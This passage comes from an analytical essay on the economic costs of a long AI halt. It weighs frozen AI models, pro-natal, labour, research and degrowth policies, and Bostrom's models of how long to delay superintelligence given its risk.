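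Frozen models would also go out of date. A model trained in 2026 has no information about the laws, drugs and software of 2040. Developers could fix much of this within the MIRI treaty's limit of 10²³ FLOP on further training. For a model with 100 billion parameters, that limit allows training on about 125 billion words, or more than a million books. The model could also look up recent facts, as many already do. It would be harder to train it to work in a way that differed greatly from anything in its original training.

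The biggest limitation is that a company can adopt a frozen model only once. The table converts the estimates above into years of growth. The last column shows for how many years each gain could raise an economy's annual growth from 1 percent to 2 percent.

| Estimate | Total gain in productivity | Equivalent years of 2% growth | Years of 2% growth instead of 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arnon, with savings frozen at 25% | 2.3% | 1 | 2 |
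| Arnon, with improving tools, by 2075 | 3.7% | 2 | 4 |
| Anthropic, with failures and bottlenecks | 6–8% | 3–4 | 6–8 |
| Anthropic, original estimate | 20% | 9 | 18 |

Even the most optimistic estimate of the gain from existing AI would not sustain ordinary growth through a twenty-year halt. The true gain is probably larger than these estimates, because the models of late 2026 are better than the ones the estimates were based on. If the newer models could halve labor costs in half of the economy, Arnon's formula would give a gain of about 15 percent, equal to seven years of ordinary growth.

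Research could add as much again. Suppose frozen AI models made every researcher 50 percent more productive, around the middle of the range Sytsma assumes for tools. That would offset a 1 percent annual decline in the number of researchers over forty years. In the earlier model with a constant number of researchers, new ideas would raise incomes by 41 percent over forty years instead of 30 percent, leaving people about 8 percent richer than without the AI.

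Adding this to an 8 percent gain from wider use gives an extra 0.4 percentage points of growth a year over a forty-year halt. That could raise annual growth from 0.6 percent to 1 percent, a substantial improvement but far less than the forecasts for advanced AI. The same assumptions add about 0.7 points a year over a twenty-year halt and only 0.3 over a sixty-year one. Most of the help would therefore come early in a halt, while the losses from a shrinking workforce would keep growing until the end.

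## Remedies for demographic and productivity decline that need no AI

If AI were halted, countries could still try to raise birth rates, put more people to work and make their researchers more productive. Raising the retirement age adds workers within a few years, whereas a child born today won't start work for at least twenty. Immigration can help a single country quickly, but it doesn't increase the world's workforce.

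### Paying for more births

Since 2010, Hungary has offered couples interest-free loans, forgiven debts for those who had children, cut mothers' income tax and subsidized family homes. AEI's *Hungary's Fertility Outcomes Highlight Pro-Natal Policy Limitations* (2025) puts the cost at around 5 percent of GDP. The government hoped to reach 2.1 children per woman by 2030. The fertility rate rose from 1.23 in 2011 to 1.61 in 2020, then fell to 1.39 in 2024. It was 1.29 in the first ten months of 2026, according to *Births Fall 3.5% in Hungary as Natural Population Decline Slows* (Gaál, 2026).

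Much of the earlier rise probably came from timing, because couples were postponing births less than before. After adjusting for this, researchers found that Hungarian fertility was fairly stable between 2010 and 2021, though it might have been lower without the subsidies.

Hungary also has fewer potential mothers. Births fell by 3.5 percent in those ten months, but the fertility rate fell by only about 1.5 percent. Portfolio.hu's *Mihez képest nincs több gyerek?* (2026) likewise attributes more of the decline in births to the number and ages of women than to falling fertility.

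In South Korea, local governments began paying families for newborns in the early 2000s, and the amounts differed between districts. *Baby Bonus, Fertility, and Missing Women* (Kim, 2024) compared districts and estimated that the country's fertility rate in 2015 would have been 4.7 percent lower (about 0.06 children per woman) without the payments. The effect seems to be lasting. But each extra birth cost about 21 times the average bonus, because most of the money went to parents who would have had the child anyway. To raise fertility to the replacement rate of 2.1 children per woman, the bonuses would have had to be 10 to 16 times larger, with each worth about a typical household's annual income.

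Korean births have since risen for 27 months in a row. The Korea Times' *Births in Korea jump 12.2% in September, fastest nine-month growth on record* (2026) gives a fertility rate of 0.90 for the third quarter, up from about 0.7 in 2023. The statistics ministry attributes the rise to more marriages, more people in their thirties and warmer attitudes to having children. The number of people in their thirties can't explain much of the rise in the fertility rate, because the rate already adjusts for the number of women at each age.

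South Korea's increase in births may not last. Xinhua's *S. Korea's births rise for 27th month in September* (2026) reports that marriages fell by 11.7 percent in September, though a holiday and an unusually high figure a year earlier explain much of the drop. Even September's fertility rate of 0.95 is less than half the replacement level.

The most encouraging evidence comes from Nordic childcare. *Causal analysis of policy effects on fertility* (Hart, Bergsvik and colleagues, 2023) describes a study of Norway, where the share of preschool children with a childcare place rose from zero to 60 percent over several decades. Each percentage point raised the number of children women had by age 35 by 0.7 percent, for a total effect of 44 percent. Small extensions of parental leave in the Nordic countries had no measurable effect. A country can make the gain from expanding childcare only once,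 and other changes can outweigh it. Norway's fertility rate has fallen from almost 2 in 2009 to about 1.4, although nearly all its small children now have childcare.

In *Is Low Fertility in High-Income Countries Here to Stay?*, Kearney and Levine (2026) expect less from such policies. They think young adults now give parenthood a lower priority than careers, friends and other pursuits, and that money does little to change this. The table converts their American estimates, and one that AEI cites, into a cost per extra birth. It assumes 3.6 million births a year and, for the cash payments, 40 million eligible households.

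| Policy | Cost per year | Rise in fertility rate | Cost per extra birth |
|---|---|---|---|
| $8,500 a year for households with women of childbearing age, high estimate | $340 billion | 0.07 | $2.2 million |
| The same payment, low estimate | $340 billion | 0.01 | $19 million |
| More spending on childcare | $280 billion | 0.02 | $6 million |
| Extra family spending, as cited by AEI | $250 billion | 0.2 | $0.6 million |

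A single payment at birth wastes less money. Deccan Herald's *Could a $70,000 baby bonus solve South Korea's fertility crisis?* discusses a proposal that would cost more than $16 billion a year. If it raised births by 20 percent, the government would pay six $70,000 bonuses for each extra child, or $420,000. The child might repay that in taxes, but only long after the government had spent it.

Cash might also work better than Hungary's loans, as the Institute for Family Studies' *Pro-Natal Policies Work, But They Come With a Hefty Price Tag* argued about Poland's nearly universal child benefit. But Poland's fertility rate has since dropped to about 1.1, below Hungary's.

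Fernández-Villaverde puts housing first. He told Works in Progress that Brazilians who won early access to housing in a lottery had half a child more on average. The effect is large, and because the winners were drawn by lottery, it is unlikely that they wanted more children to begin with. But a lottery helps only a few people at a time. If a government gave everyone a cheap mortgage without allowing more construction, rising house prices would cancel much of the benefit.

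Even a successful family policy would do little to raise incomes during a forty-year halt. If births rose by 10 percent almost immediately, the workforce would be about 4 percent larger after forty years, but the population would be at least 4 percent larger too, so output per person would hardly change. Total output would be higher, which would help with public debt.

### Employing more people

Rich countries have many adults who could work but don't. The OECD's *Employment Outlook 2025* (Bassanini, Farchy and colleagues, 2025) estimates what would happen if more of them did. Its baseline assumes that output per worker keeps growing as it did from 2006 to 2019 and that people of each age and sex keep starting and leaving jobs at today's rates. Under these assumptions, aging reduces growth in output per person from 1.0 percent a year to an average of 0.6 percent until 2060.

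If women were as likely to have a job as men, annual growth would be 0.2 percentage points higher. Women's employment would have to rise from 67 to 82 percent, and somebody would have to take over part of their unpaid work. Women in OECD countries spend about four hours a day on housework and care, and men about two. GDP excludes unpaid work, so it overstates the gain. If a woman takes a job and pays someone else to look after her father, GDP rises by both wages, though her father gets no more care.

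Keeping older people in work longer could add about as much again to growth. If older people in every country left work as slowly as those in the best tenth of OECD countries, growth would rise by nearly 0.2 percentage points. In France, Italy and Spain, this could offset the whole slowdown from aging. Japan and South Korea would gain less than 0.05 points because so many of their older people already work. Many people would be healthy enough to retire later, since the average sixty-year-old in the OECD can expect 23 more years of life, 17 of them in full health. But problems such as a bad back may force people in physical jobs like roofing to stop earlier than office workers.

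Later retirement helps fund pensions by adding contributors and reducing the number of pensioners. The OECD expects 52 people over 65 for every 100 of working age in 2060. If pensions equal half the average wage, they cost 26 percent of wages. If about 7 of those 52 people are aged 65 to 67 and they all keep working, the share falls to 21 percent.

A government can start raising the retirement age within a few years, and the policy would work even if every country adopted it. In 2025, Denmark's parliament voted to raise the retirement age to 70 by 2040. The main obstacle is political. France raised its minimum pension age from 62 to 64 in 2023 despite huge protests, but suspended the increase two years later.

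### Immigration

Bassanini and colleagues estimate that a high rate of immigration would add 0.13 percentage points to annual growth per person in the median OECD country, compared with no migration. The high rate is 0.61 percent of the population a year, or about 8 million people across the OECD. They set this target for each country separately and did not check whether enough people would leave the rest of the world to meet it.

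Some traditional sources of migrants are shrinking as fertility falls there. Thompson notes that Mexico now has a lower fertility rate than the United States, and Fernández-Villaverde puts Egypt's at about 2.3 children per woman, down from almost 4. Sub-Saharan Africa will have plenty of young workers throughout a forty-year halt, but rich countries would have to compete for them and persuade their own voters to accept them.

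Migration can also make the world's workers more productive. A Nigerian engineer who moves to Germany gets better equipment and can often produce several times as much. A scientist who joins a well-funded laboratory may make discoveries that people everywhere can use. But Nigeria loses an engineer, and migration raises the world's productivity this way only while workers can produce much more in some countries than in others.

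### Finding more researchers

The number of researchers can grow in a shrinking population if more people get the chance to do research. Bell, Chetty and colleagues (2019), in *Who Becomes an Inventor in America?*, linked patent records to tax records for 1.2 million inventors. Children from the richest 1 percent of families were ten times as likely to become inventors as children from the poorer half of families. Differences in ability explained only part of this gap, because even poor children with excellent math scores seldom became inventors.

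Exposure to inventors seems to strongly affect whether children become inventors. Girls who grew up near many female inventors in a field were more likely to invent in that field, while nearby male inventors had no such effect on them. If women, minorities and children from poorer families invented as often as white men from rich families, the United States would have four times as many inventors. Bell and colleagues called these missing inventors "lost Einsteins".

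Fourfold is an upper limit, since no country has come close to removing all these differences, and many of the missing inventors are now doing other useful work. Charles Jones pointed out that there is more room to add researchers worldwide, especially in China and India. In the earlier model of idea production, doubling the number of researchers over forty years would leave people 5 to 7 percent richer than keeping the number constant, and tripling it would leave them 8 to 13 percent richer.

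Governments can recruit engineers and foreign graduates within a few years. Mentoring ten-year-olds takes about as long to produce results as having more children, because the ten-year-olds need fifteen or twenty years to become experienced researchers. But mentoring costs far less than $2 million per child.

### Science funding, building and energy

Governments could also get more from the researchers they have. Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2011), in *Incentives and Creativity*, compared biologists funded by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute with similarly accomplished biologists on ordinary government grants. The institute supports people for years and tolerates early failure, while the government mostly funds specific projects. The institute's biologists published 96 percent more papers in the top 1 percent by citations. They may have been more promising in ways the comparison missed,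 and few scientists are as accomplished as either group, so the result may not apply to most.

Reducing paperwork would help more people. In a 2018 survey, American scientists with federal grants said administration took up 44 percent of their research time. Cutting that to 30 percent would give them 25 percent more time for the research itself. But universities do only about a tenth of American research and development by spending, so in the earlier model this would raise incomes by less than 1 percent after forty years. The model may undervalue university research because companies build on it.

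Looser building rules might do more. Goolsbee and Syverson (2023) found that output per construction worker in the United States fell by about 40 percent between 1970 and 2020. Construction is about 4 percent of the economy, so doubling its productivity would free about 2 percent of the economy's resources for other uses. More homes in expensive cities would also let people move to better jobs. Hsieh and Moretti (2019) estimated that stricter housing rules in New York, San Francisco and San Jose had lowered American output by 3.7 percent, but other economists have found errors in their calculations.

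Energy costs Americans about 6 percent of GDP. Halving its price would save them 3 percent of GDP, and somewhat more as people found new uses for it. Faster permits for power lines and reactors could help lower the price, but nobody has shown that they would halve it.

### Genetic enhancement

Yudkowsky and Soares suggest making some people intelligent enough to solve the alignment problem before anyone builds superintelligence. They care less about the number of researchers than about having a few who are more capable than anyone alive today.

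The nearest available method is embryo selection. A couple using in vitro fertilization (IVF) has several embryos, and a laboratory estimates from each one's DNA how it might score on an intelligence test. The couple then chooses the highest. The expected gain over a random choice is

gain = spread of predicted scores among the embryos × expected lead of the best one

The highest-scoring of ten embryos is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. In *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement*, Shulman and Bostrom (2014) calculated that if predictions captured every genetic influence on intelligence, the standard deviation among embryos would be about 7.5 IQ points and choosing the best of ten would gain about 11.5. Real predictions are much less accurate, and Karavani and colleagues (2019) put the gain at about 2.5 points in *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited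 Utility*. Better data should raise that number, but many couples get fewer than ten usable embryos.

A small rise in the average score causes a much larger proportional rise in the number of very high scorers. If scores rose by 5 points, nearly three times as many of the selected children would score above 145. But if only 2 percent of parents used the method, the number of people above 145 in that generation would rise by less than 4 percent. A gain of 11.5 points would raise it by 17 percent. Children selected at the start of a forty-year halt would begin doing research about 25 years later, when the halt was more than half over.

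To produce people far more intelligent than anyone alive today, scientists would probably have to select embryos over several generations in the laboratory, turning cells from the chosen embryos into eggs and sperm for the next generation. They have made working eggs from stem cells in mice, but not in humans. Editing genes is difficult because thousands of them affect intelligence, each only slightly. Enhancing adults would be faster, but nobody knows how to do it.

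Some people object to discarding any embryos. Others fear that the rich would buy advantages for their children, that parents would feel pressured to take part, or that governments would revive the coercive eugenics of the twentieth century. Public funding could reduce the fear about the rich, and a ban on compulsion could reduce the fear of coercive eugenics. A harder problem is that some genetic variants associated with more education are also associated with autism and bipolar disorder, so parents might choose risks they don't understand for a child who can't consent. Current predictions are also less accurate for people without European ancestry. Supporters reply that parents already screen embryos for serious diseases and spend heavily on their children's education. That is a reasonable argument for letting parents choose, but a weaker argument for a government program that needs the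 children for a research project.

### What a determined package could add

The next table gives rough estimates of the world's gains over a forty-year halt. It leaves out immigration and assumes that countries achieve two thirds of the OECD's potential gains from employing more women and older people.

| Remedy | Assumed success | Gain in income per person after 40 years | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
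| Family policy | 10% more births | About 0 | Good on timing, mixed on costs |
| More women and older people in work | Two thirds of potential | 11% | Good |
| More researchers | Twice as many | 5–7% | Fair |
| Less paperwork in science | 25% more research time at universities | Less than 1% | Weak |
| Easier building and cheaper energy | Construction twice as productive, energy half the price | 5% | Weak |
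| Embryo selection | 2% of births | About 0 | Speculative |

Together, these gains would make people about 24 percent richer after forty years, equal to about half a percentage point of growth a year. Roughly half of that comes from employing more people, the part with the best evidence. However, the OECD based its figures on simple arithmetic about who works, and it assumed older workers stay as productive as younger ones.

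The package would raise growth from 0.5 percent a year to about 1 percent, a boost similar to that from existing AI. Even in the bad case, where the whole world ages like Japan and its research workforce shrinks, the package and existing AI together could produce slow growth instead of stagnation. They would not make up for the growth lost to a halt, since a world that kept developing AI could adopt the same policies.

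In a much longer halt, higher birth rates would matter more than later retirement or higher employment among women. People can postpone retirement only so far, and women's employment stops adding to growth once women work as much as men. Higher birth rates do almost nothing for incomes in the first forty years, but over a century they would largely determine the number of workers and researchers. A government that expected such a long halt would have to start paying for more children decades before it saw any benefit.

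## Degrowth and steady-state economics

A group of mostly European economists and environmental scientists argue that rich countries do not need economic growth. If they are right, an AI halt that ended growth in those countries would do much less harm than the stagnation objection assumes.

### Planned and unplanned ends to growth

The economist Herman Daly advocated a steady-state economy, which uses a constant flow of materials and energy (throughput) that is small enough for nature to sustain. The value of output can still rise in such an economy if people learn to make better things from the same materials.

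Degrowth is a planned, democratic reduction in the throughput of rich countries, and its advocates expect GDP to fall as a result. *Financing ‘sustainable welfare’* (Langridge and Büchs, 2026) treats it as the way for rich countries to reach a steady state. Post-growth is an umbrella term for these and similar ideas. A milder view, which the environmental economist Jeroen van den Bergh calls agrowth, is that governments should choose good policies and ignore whether GDP rises or falls.

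A halt to AI would bring about none of these. It would restrict new knowledge but not the use of materials, which is nearly the reverse of what Daly wanted. The economy might well keep growing slowly, and if growth did stop, nobody would have planned for it. The economist Parrique (2025) writes in *A response to the Financial Times* that equating a recession with degrowth is like comparing an amputation to a diet because both cause weight loss.

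The fullest statement of the case is *Post-growth* (2025), a review in The Lancet Planetary Health by Kallis, Hickel and seven other leading advocates. Like critics of a halt, they think stagnation would be dangerous in today's economies, because jobs, public services and political stability depend on growth. But they think governments could remove that dependence. Supporters of a halt who use this reply therefore also have to support large economic reforms.

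### The ecological argument

Kallis and colleagues write that humanity has crossed six of nine planetary boundaries, estimated safe limits on pressures such as carbon emissions and freshwater use. Growth would matter less if countries could decouple it from environmental damage. Decoupling is relative when damage grows more slowly than output, and absolute when damage falls while output grows. If output grows by 2 percent a year and material use per unit of output falls by 1 percent, total material use still grows by about 1 percent.

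For materials, relative decoupling is common, but reviews have found no sustained absolute decoupling. One reason is the rebound effect. If carmakers learn to use less steel per car, cars get cheaper and people buy more of them. Estimates of the rebound in energy use for the United States, Britain and some other European countries range from 78 to 101 percent, which means greater efficiency saved at most about a fifth of the energy one would expect.

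Carbon emissions are the best counterexample. Several rich countries reduced theirs between 2005 and 2015 while their economies grew, even counting the emissions from making their imports. Kallis and colleagues reply that growth was unusually slow in those years and that the cuts were too small. They say Britain would have to cut emissions by 10 percent a year to stay within its fair share of the remaining carbon budget, twice the rate it has promised.

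The Cambridge economist Jonathan Aldred argued this year that rich countries could return to within planetary boundaries without reducing GDP. Parrique (2026), in *A response to Jonathan Aldred*, objects that celebrated cases such as Romania and Ireland look much worse after adjusting for recessions, imports and distorted statistics. Irish GDP, for example, includes large profits that foreign companies record in Ireland but earn mostly elsewhere.

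Growth makes less difference to the climate problem than this dispute suggests. To cut emissions by 10 percent a year, a country would have to reduce emissions per unit of output by 11.8 percent a year if its economy grew by 2 percent, by 10 percent if it stood still, and by 8.2 percent if it shrank by 2 percent. In every case, most of the cut has to come from cleaner technology. Growth matters more for materials, which are harder to replace. If two equal-sized economies become equally efficient in their use of materials, but one grows by 2 percent a year and the other not at all, the growing economy will be using 2.2 times as much material as the other after forty years.

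The argument is strongest against the explosive growth that some people expect from AI. O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) warn in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* that such growth could be catastrophic for the environment, because the scale of the economy would probably outweigh any gains in efficiency. Avoiding that damage would be a benefit of a halt, though governments could also limit pollution and resource use directly.

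### Income and life satisfaction

Post-growth economists also argue that more income does little for people who already have enough. In the 1970s, the economist Richard Easterlin noticed that richer people are happier than poorer people at any given time, but that average happiness does not seem to rise as a country gets richer over the long run. This could be because people get used to higher incomes or compare themselves with neighbors who are also getting richer.

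Kallis and colleagues add that countries typically meet basic goals for health, education, clean water and energy at a GDP of about $15,000 per person in 2011 prices, roughly a quarter of the American level. They also cite the Genuine Progress Indicator, which subtracts costs such as pollution from economic activity. It peaked worldwide in 1978 at about $7,000 per person, but the result depends a good deal on which costs researchers subtract.

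Other economists doubt that any such level of "enough" exists. In 2013, Betsey Stevenson and Justin Wolfers compared income and life satisfaction within and between countries and found no income above which life satisfaction stopped rising. Life satisfaction rises with the logarithm of income, so each doubling of income adds about the same amount, although an extra thousand dollars adds much less for a rich person than for a poor one.

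The table shows what this would mean over a forty-year halt if each doubling of income added half a point to life satisfaction on a scale from 0 to 10.

| Growth per year | Income after 40 years (today = 1) | Gain in life satisfaction |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 0 |
| 1% | 1.5 | 0.3 |
| 2% | 2.2 | 0.6 |
| 5% | 7.0 | 1.4 |

On these numbers, growing at 1 percent when 5 percent was possible would lower people's happiness by about 1.1 points, which is a lot. If Easterlin is right, the loss would be almost zero. Its size depends on how much of the link between income and happiness comes from being richer than other people, which comparisons at a single point in time can't show. Kallis and colleagues concede that the long-run evidence varies with the countries, the period and the measure of well-being.

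They also concede that recessions make people unhappy. Happiness seems to follow income when GDP falls, even if it doesn't when GDP rises. So this argument offers some reassurance about slow growth but little about a shrinking economy.

### How much research supports degrowth

Savin and van den Bergh's *Reviewing studies of degrowth* examined 561 publications with "degrowth" or "post-growth" in their titles and judged almost 90 percent to be opinion rather than analysis. Only 17 used a formal model, 31 analyzed quantitative data, and 23 qualitative data, mostly from interviews. Many of the samples were small or unrepresentative. Most of the few studies of public support concluded that degrowth was politically infeasible.

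The review caused an uproar. Kallis called it "a bad-faith hit piece", and Parrique argued that its sampling and methods were flawed. The sample included 84 items such as letters, editorials and conference papers, which seldom contain new data, and 28 literature reviews. But even without these, the 71 studies with models or data would make up at most 16 percent of the remaining articles and book chapters.

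A better defense is that a search by title misses most of the relevant evidence. Researchers who study happiness, material use or public health rarely put "degrowth" in their titles, and Kallis and colleagues deliberately included such work. That work supports particular premises, but no country has tried to shrink its whole economy on purpose, and the work does not show that one could do so without serious harm.

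The closest substitutes are computer models of Canada and France. In both, slower growth lowers emissions, and shorter working hours prevent mass unemployment. Public debt rises, but not to unsustainable levels. Kallis and colleagues acknowledge that modelers can't calibrate reforms like these to historical experience, and that the national models need to account better for trade and capital flows.

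### Poor countries

Post-growth economists generally want poor countries to produce more. At 4 percent annual growth, a country with an income of $5,000 per person would take 28 years to reach $15,000, and at 2 percent it would take 55 years. Much of this growth can come from adopting technology that rich countries already have, so a halt would not prevent it. But a worldwide halt would deny poor countries whatever growth advanced AI could have added, and the case for degrowth does not justify dismissing that loss.

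Degrowth in rich countries could hurt poor countries that depend on exporting to them. Kallis and colleagues accept this, but argue that rich countries now take materials and labor from poor ones on unfair terms, so buying less could free those resources for local needs. They note that this analysis contradicts mainstream development economics. Workers in export industries, such as garment workers in Bangladesh, would need other jobs before they saw any benefit.

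### Pensions and care without growth

The hardest question for this view is who would pay for old people. In *Welfare systems without economic growth*, Corlet Walker, Druckman and Jackson identify five difficulties: maintaining funding, paying for services whose relative cost rises, ending welfare systems' own reliance on growth, meeting greater needs on a finite planet, and overcoming political resistance. They limit their review to rich countries and present these as unsolved research problems.

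Langridge and Büchs found that none of the funding proposals is fully independent of growth. Taxes on income and spending raise less when the economy shrinks. Wealth taxes also raise less, because the prices of houses and shares tend to drop. A tax on each square meter of land would lose less revenue. Governments could also create new money, but if the economy can't produce more, prices will eventually rise.

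In a steady state, stable revenue can pay for stable needs, but an aging population needs more pensions and care while revenue stays flat. Langridge and Büchs point out that the models in which economies remain stable without growth often assume that the population does not age, which leaves out the main problem a society would face under an AI halt.

In *Report on Growth Dependencies*, Corlet Walker and Leoni (2026) model the British economy with an aging population. In their model, rising taxes on carbon and materials from 2030 keep output per person near its 2022 level until 2070, which is stagnation in the strict sense. Without other reforms, welfare spending reaches 31 percent of GDP and public debt becomes unsustainable, even though taxes rise to French or Scandinavian levels.

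With pension and health reforms, welfare spending in 2070 is 26.3 percent of GDP. The state pension age rises to 70 by 2062, and from 2040 the state pension rises only with prices. Many public employees' pensions are frozen between 2040 and 2060. At 2 percent inflation, a teacher who retired in 2040 would lose about a third of her pension's purchasing power by 2060. The reforms stabilize the debt only when combined with permanently low interest rates and a gradual 20 percent cut in working hours, which limits unemployment.

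The full package returns debt to its level before the Covid-19 pandemic, and Britain provides 56 percent more health care than in 2025. The average state pension is about 10 percent higher in real terms than in 2024. However, low interest rates leave company pension funds that promise fixed benefits short of money, and even contributions of 40 percent of salary don't close the shortfall.

Some of the improvement comes from favorable assumptions. Corlet Walker and Leoni exclude the growth in health costs from new technology and chronic disease, and call their health assumptions "somewhat arbitrary". Part of the saving comes from spending less on new treatments, which are among the things critics of a halt most want. British pension funds also earn much of their income abroad, where returns would probably fall if other rich countries stopped growing too. Britain's population grows by about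 0.4 percent a year in the model, so Britain faces an easier test than South Korea would.

Degrowth would ease the shortage of carers if it moved people out of less useful work. Suppose an aging country needs to raise the share of its workers in health and care from 10 to 15 percent. The share in all other work then falls from 90 to 85 percent, so other production falls by about 6 percent. A rich country could bear that without much hardship, especially if the cuts fell on luxuries.

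Shorter working hours fit an aging country less well. If output stays constant while each hour of work produces 1 percent more every year, a 40-hour week has to fall to 27 hours over forty years to keep everyone employed. If the workforce also shrinks by 1 percent a year, hours don't need to fall, and cutting them would make the shortage of nurses worse.

The model of Britain is some evidence that an aging country could get through decades without growth, but only if pensioners accept less than they were promised and workers pay more tax. Corlet Walker, Druckman and Jackson (2024) acknowledge in *Growth dependency in the welfare state*, a separate study of British social care, that stagnation and recession are currently associated with poor health and well-being.

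### Post-growth writers on AI

A few post-growth researchers have written about advanced AI. Pueyo (2018), in *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence*, imagines that engineers have solved the technical side of alignment and that superintelligent systems run companies in a barely regulated market. In this scenario, the companies that keep the most earnings grow fastest and displace the others. Competition therefore pushes wages, taxes and even payments to shareholders towards the minimum, so the rich lose out too. Pueyo thinks this gives wealthy people a reason to support degrowth.

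O'Neill and colleagues argue that companies competing for profit are unlikely to build AI that serves human well-being. They would give AI systems several goals to meet adequately instead of one to maximize, limit the energy or computing power that AI can use, and put the big AI laboratories under collective ownership. Like Aguirre, they prefer AI tools to agents that act by themselves. Their proposed policies do not include a halt, and they believe artificial general intelligence has enormous potential to improve people's lives under a different economic system.

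*Pausing AI vs degrowth in rich countries*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticizes effective altruists for rejecting degrowth on the grounds that growth is good and stopping it is impossible, when others say the same about AI. The comparison is fair but incomplete. Degrowth would take away income that people already have, while a halt would mostly deny them future gains. Voters usually resent losing existing income much more.

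### Cures and catastrophes

If extra income adds little to the lives of people in rich countries, growth figures overstate the importance of most of the consumption they would forgo under a halt. Medical progress is different, because sharing existing treatments more fairly can't make up for cures that nobody has found. Corlet Walker and Leoni note that Italy has the highest life expectancy of the four countries they compare, despite some of the worst social and economic conditions. That is good evidence that a country can use known medicine well without being especially rich, but known medicine can't cure Alzheimer's disease. A post-growth government could spend more on medical research, and O'Neill and colleagues would like AI tools to assist with it, but a halt would rule out the most capable ones.

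The reply also does little to answer the claim about catastrophe. If growth is pushing the planet towards ecological collapse, slower growth would remove some of the danger, although it would also leave less money for safety. But nuclear weapons and engineered viruses would remain dangerous however little people consumed. North Korea has built nuclear weapons despite being one of the poorest countries in the world.

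## Weighing the costs of delay against lower AI risk

Whether a halt is worthwhile depends on whose interests count and on how quickly AI becomes safer during it. Many people alive today would die during a long halt, so someone who cares only about people now living will usually want a short delay or none. Someone who cares equally about everyone who might ever live could accept a very long delay for a small gain in safety.

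### What people alive today stand to gain

In the paper on timing superintelligence, Bostrom counts only the interests of existing people, who have about 40 years left to live on average. He assumes that a successful superintelligence would cure aging and keep everyone's yearly risk of death at the level of a healthy twenty-year-old, about 0.07 percent. People would then live another 1,400 years on average. If launching superintelligence kills everyone with probability *x*, it still raises life expectancy as long as

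(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

which means that *x* must be below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97 percent.

Almost all of this depends on a cure for aging. If AI added only 20 years, so that people could expect 60 more years instead of 40, the threshold would be 1 − 40/60, or 33 percent. If those 60 years were also twice as good as life today, it would be 67 percent.

### How long existing people should wait

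The 97 percent threshold compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it, but a halt only postpones the launch. In Bostrom's timing model, people die at a constant rate of 2.5 percent a year until the launch, and AI risk falls by a fixed percentage every year as safety research advances. The best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to

risk at launch = (0.025 − 0.0007) / (0.025 + *r*)

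where *r* is the rate at which the risk falls. If it falls by 5 percent a year, *r* is about 0.051 and people should launch at a risk of 32 percent. At that point, another year of research would cut the risk by about 1.6 percentage points. But everyone would also have a 2.5 percent chance of dying that year and missing a launch that had a 68 percent chance of success, which costs about as much as the research gains.

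The table shows the best wait for several starting risks.

| Yearly fall in AI risk | Launch once risk is below | Wait from 10% | Wait from 20% | Wait from 50% | Wait from 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | None | None | None | 14 years |
| 5% | 32% | None | None | 9 years | 18 years |
| 10% | 19% | None | 8 months | 9 years | 14 years |
| 50% | 3% | 1.6 years | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |

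Very fast and very slow research both favor short waits, as they do under Binder's rule for maximizing humanity's chance of survival. A wait of decades makes sense only if the starting risk is very high and research makes slow but real progress.

The best wait is longer if people value each future year 3 percent less than the year before, because centuries of extra life are then worth much less to them. The highest risk at which launching now is better than never launching drops from 97 to 44 percent. If the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by 5 percent a year, the best wait grows from 9 to 15 years. But Bostrom points out that if life after superintelligence would be far better than life today, impatient people will want it sooner.

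Better medicine without superintelligence would also make waiting safer. If it gave people 80 more years instead of 40, the nine-year wait would lengthen to 19. Bostrom thinks an expected 90 percent drop in the rate of aging could justify waiting 50 years, but he doesn't estimate how likely such a breakthrough is. The missing estimate is a considerable gap in the argument, since a long halt would leave decades for ordinary medical research.

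The constant death rate of 2.5 percent a year also overstates the harm of waiting. It implies about 205 million deaths in the first year, but only about 62 million people, or 0.75 percent of the population, die each year. Most people with forty years left will die towards the end of that time. If the death rate stayed at 0.75 percent, the nine-year wait would become 29 years. The rate will rise as today's population ages, so the best wait is somewhere in between. For a 10 percent risk that falls by 10 percent a year, the best wait would be about five years instead of none.

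The best launch date also differs from person to person. If the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by 5 percent a year, someone with ten years to live should want superintelligence now, while someone with sixty years should want to wait about 15 years. Bostrom argues that giving extra weight to the worst off favors an earlier launch, because the old, sick and poor have less to lose. He also describes how a delay could repeat, because if the people in charge are always healthy and fairly young, each new group may prefer to wait a few more decades.

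Safety research may also be much more productive once developers have the finished system and can test it. Bostrom therefore favors moving quickly until then and pausing for months or a few years before full use. If a halt began now, researchers would work for decades without the system they most need to study. Supporters of a halt can answer that companies in a close race may not stop at the last moment, and Bostrom admits that any lead one company has is now only a few months.

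### Objections to counting only the living

One critic noticed a footnote in which Bostrom allows the risk to stand for the share of humanity that dies at the launch. If superintelligence were certain to kill 97 percent of people and let the other 3 percent live for 1,400 years, the average person would live 42 more years instead of 40. Launching would be worthwhile by this standard, although almost everyone would call it monstrous. Yet a 97 percent chance that everyone dies seems even worse, because killing 97 percent of people would leave survivors who could have children.

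Bostrom replied that the simple model shows only when a launch raises life expectancy, and that this doesn't make the risk acceptable. He added that killing randomly chosen people may be morally different from letting technology advance, and that the deal leaves survivors and victims with very unequal lives. In making these fair points, he concedes that life expectancy leaves out much of what matters. The more elaborate models have the same weakness. Under them, launching is the better choice in the example above, at a 32 percent risk of killing everyone.

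Critics also object that existing people want more than long lives for themselves. They want their children to grow up and humanity to survive, and many would rather live in a world they understand than live for centuries. Bostrom discusses family ties but thinks they may roughly cancel out, since people who love their children also love their aging parents. His reply doesn't address people's wish for humanity to survive.

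People disagree about how strong that wish is. Some cite falling birth rates and rising public debt as evidence that most people care little about distant generations, while others cite climate policy and rules for storing nuclear waste safely for centuries. Neither measures how people feel about extinction, since someone can want no children and still be horrified at the thought of everyone dying.

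Even a modest concern for the future can justify a much longer wait. With the same starting risk of 50 percent, falling by 5 percent a year, the best wait for purely selfish people is nine years, which gives them a life expectancy of about 774 years. If they would give up a tenth of that for future generations, they could wait about 22 years, and the risk at launch would fall from 32 to 16 percent.

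### Cures that come too late

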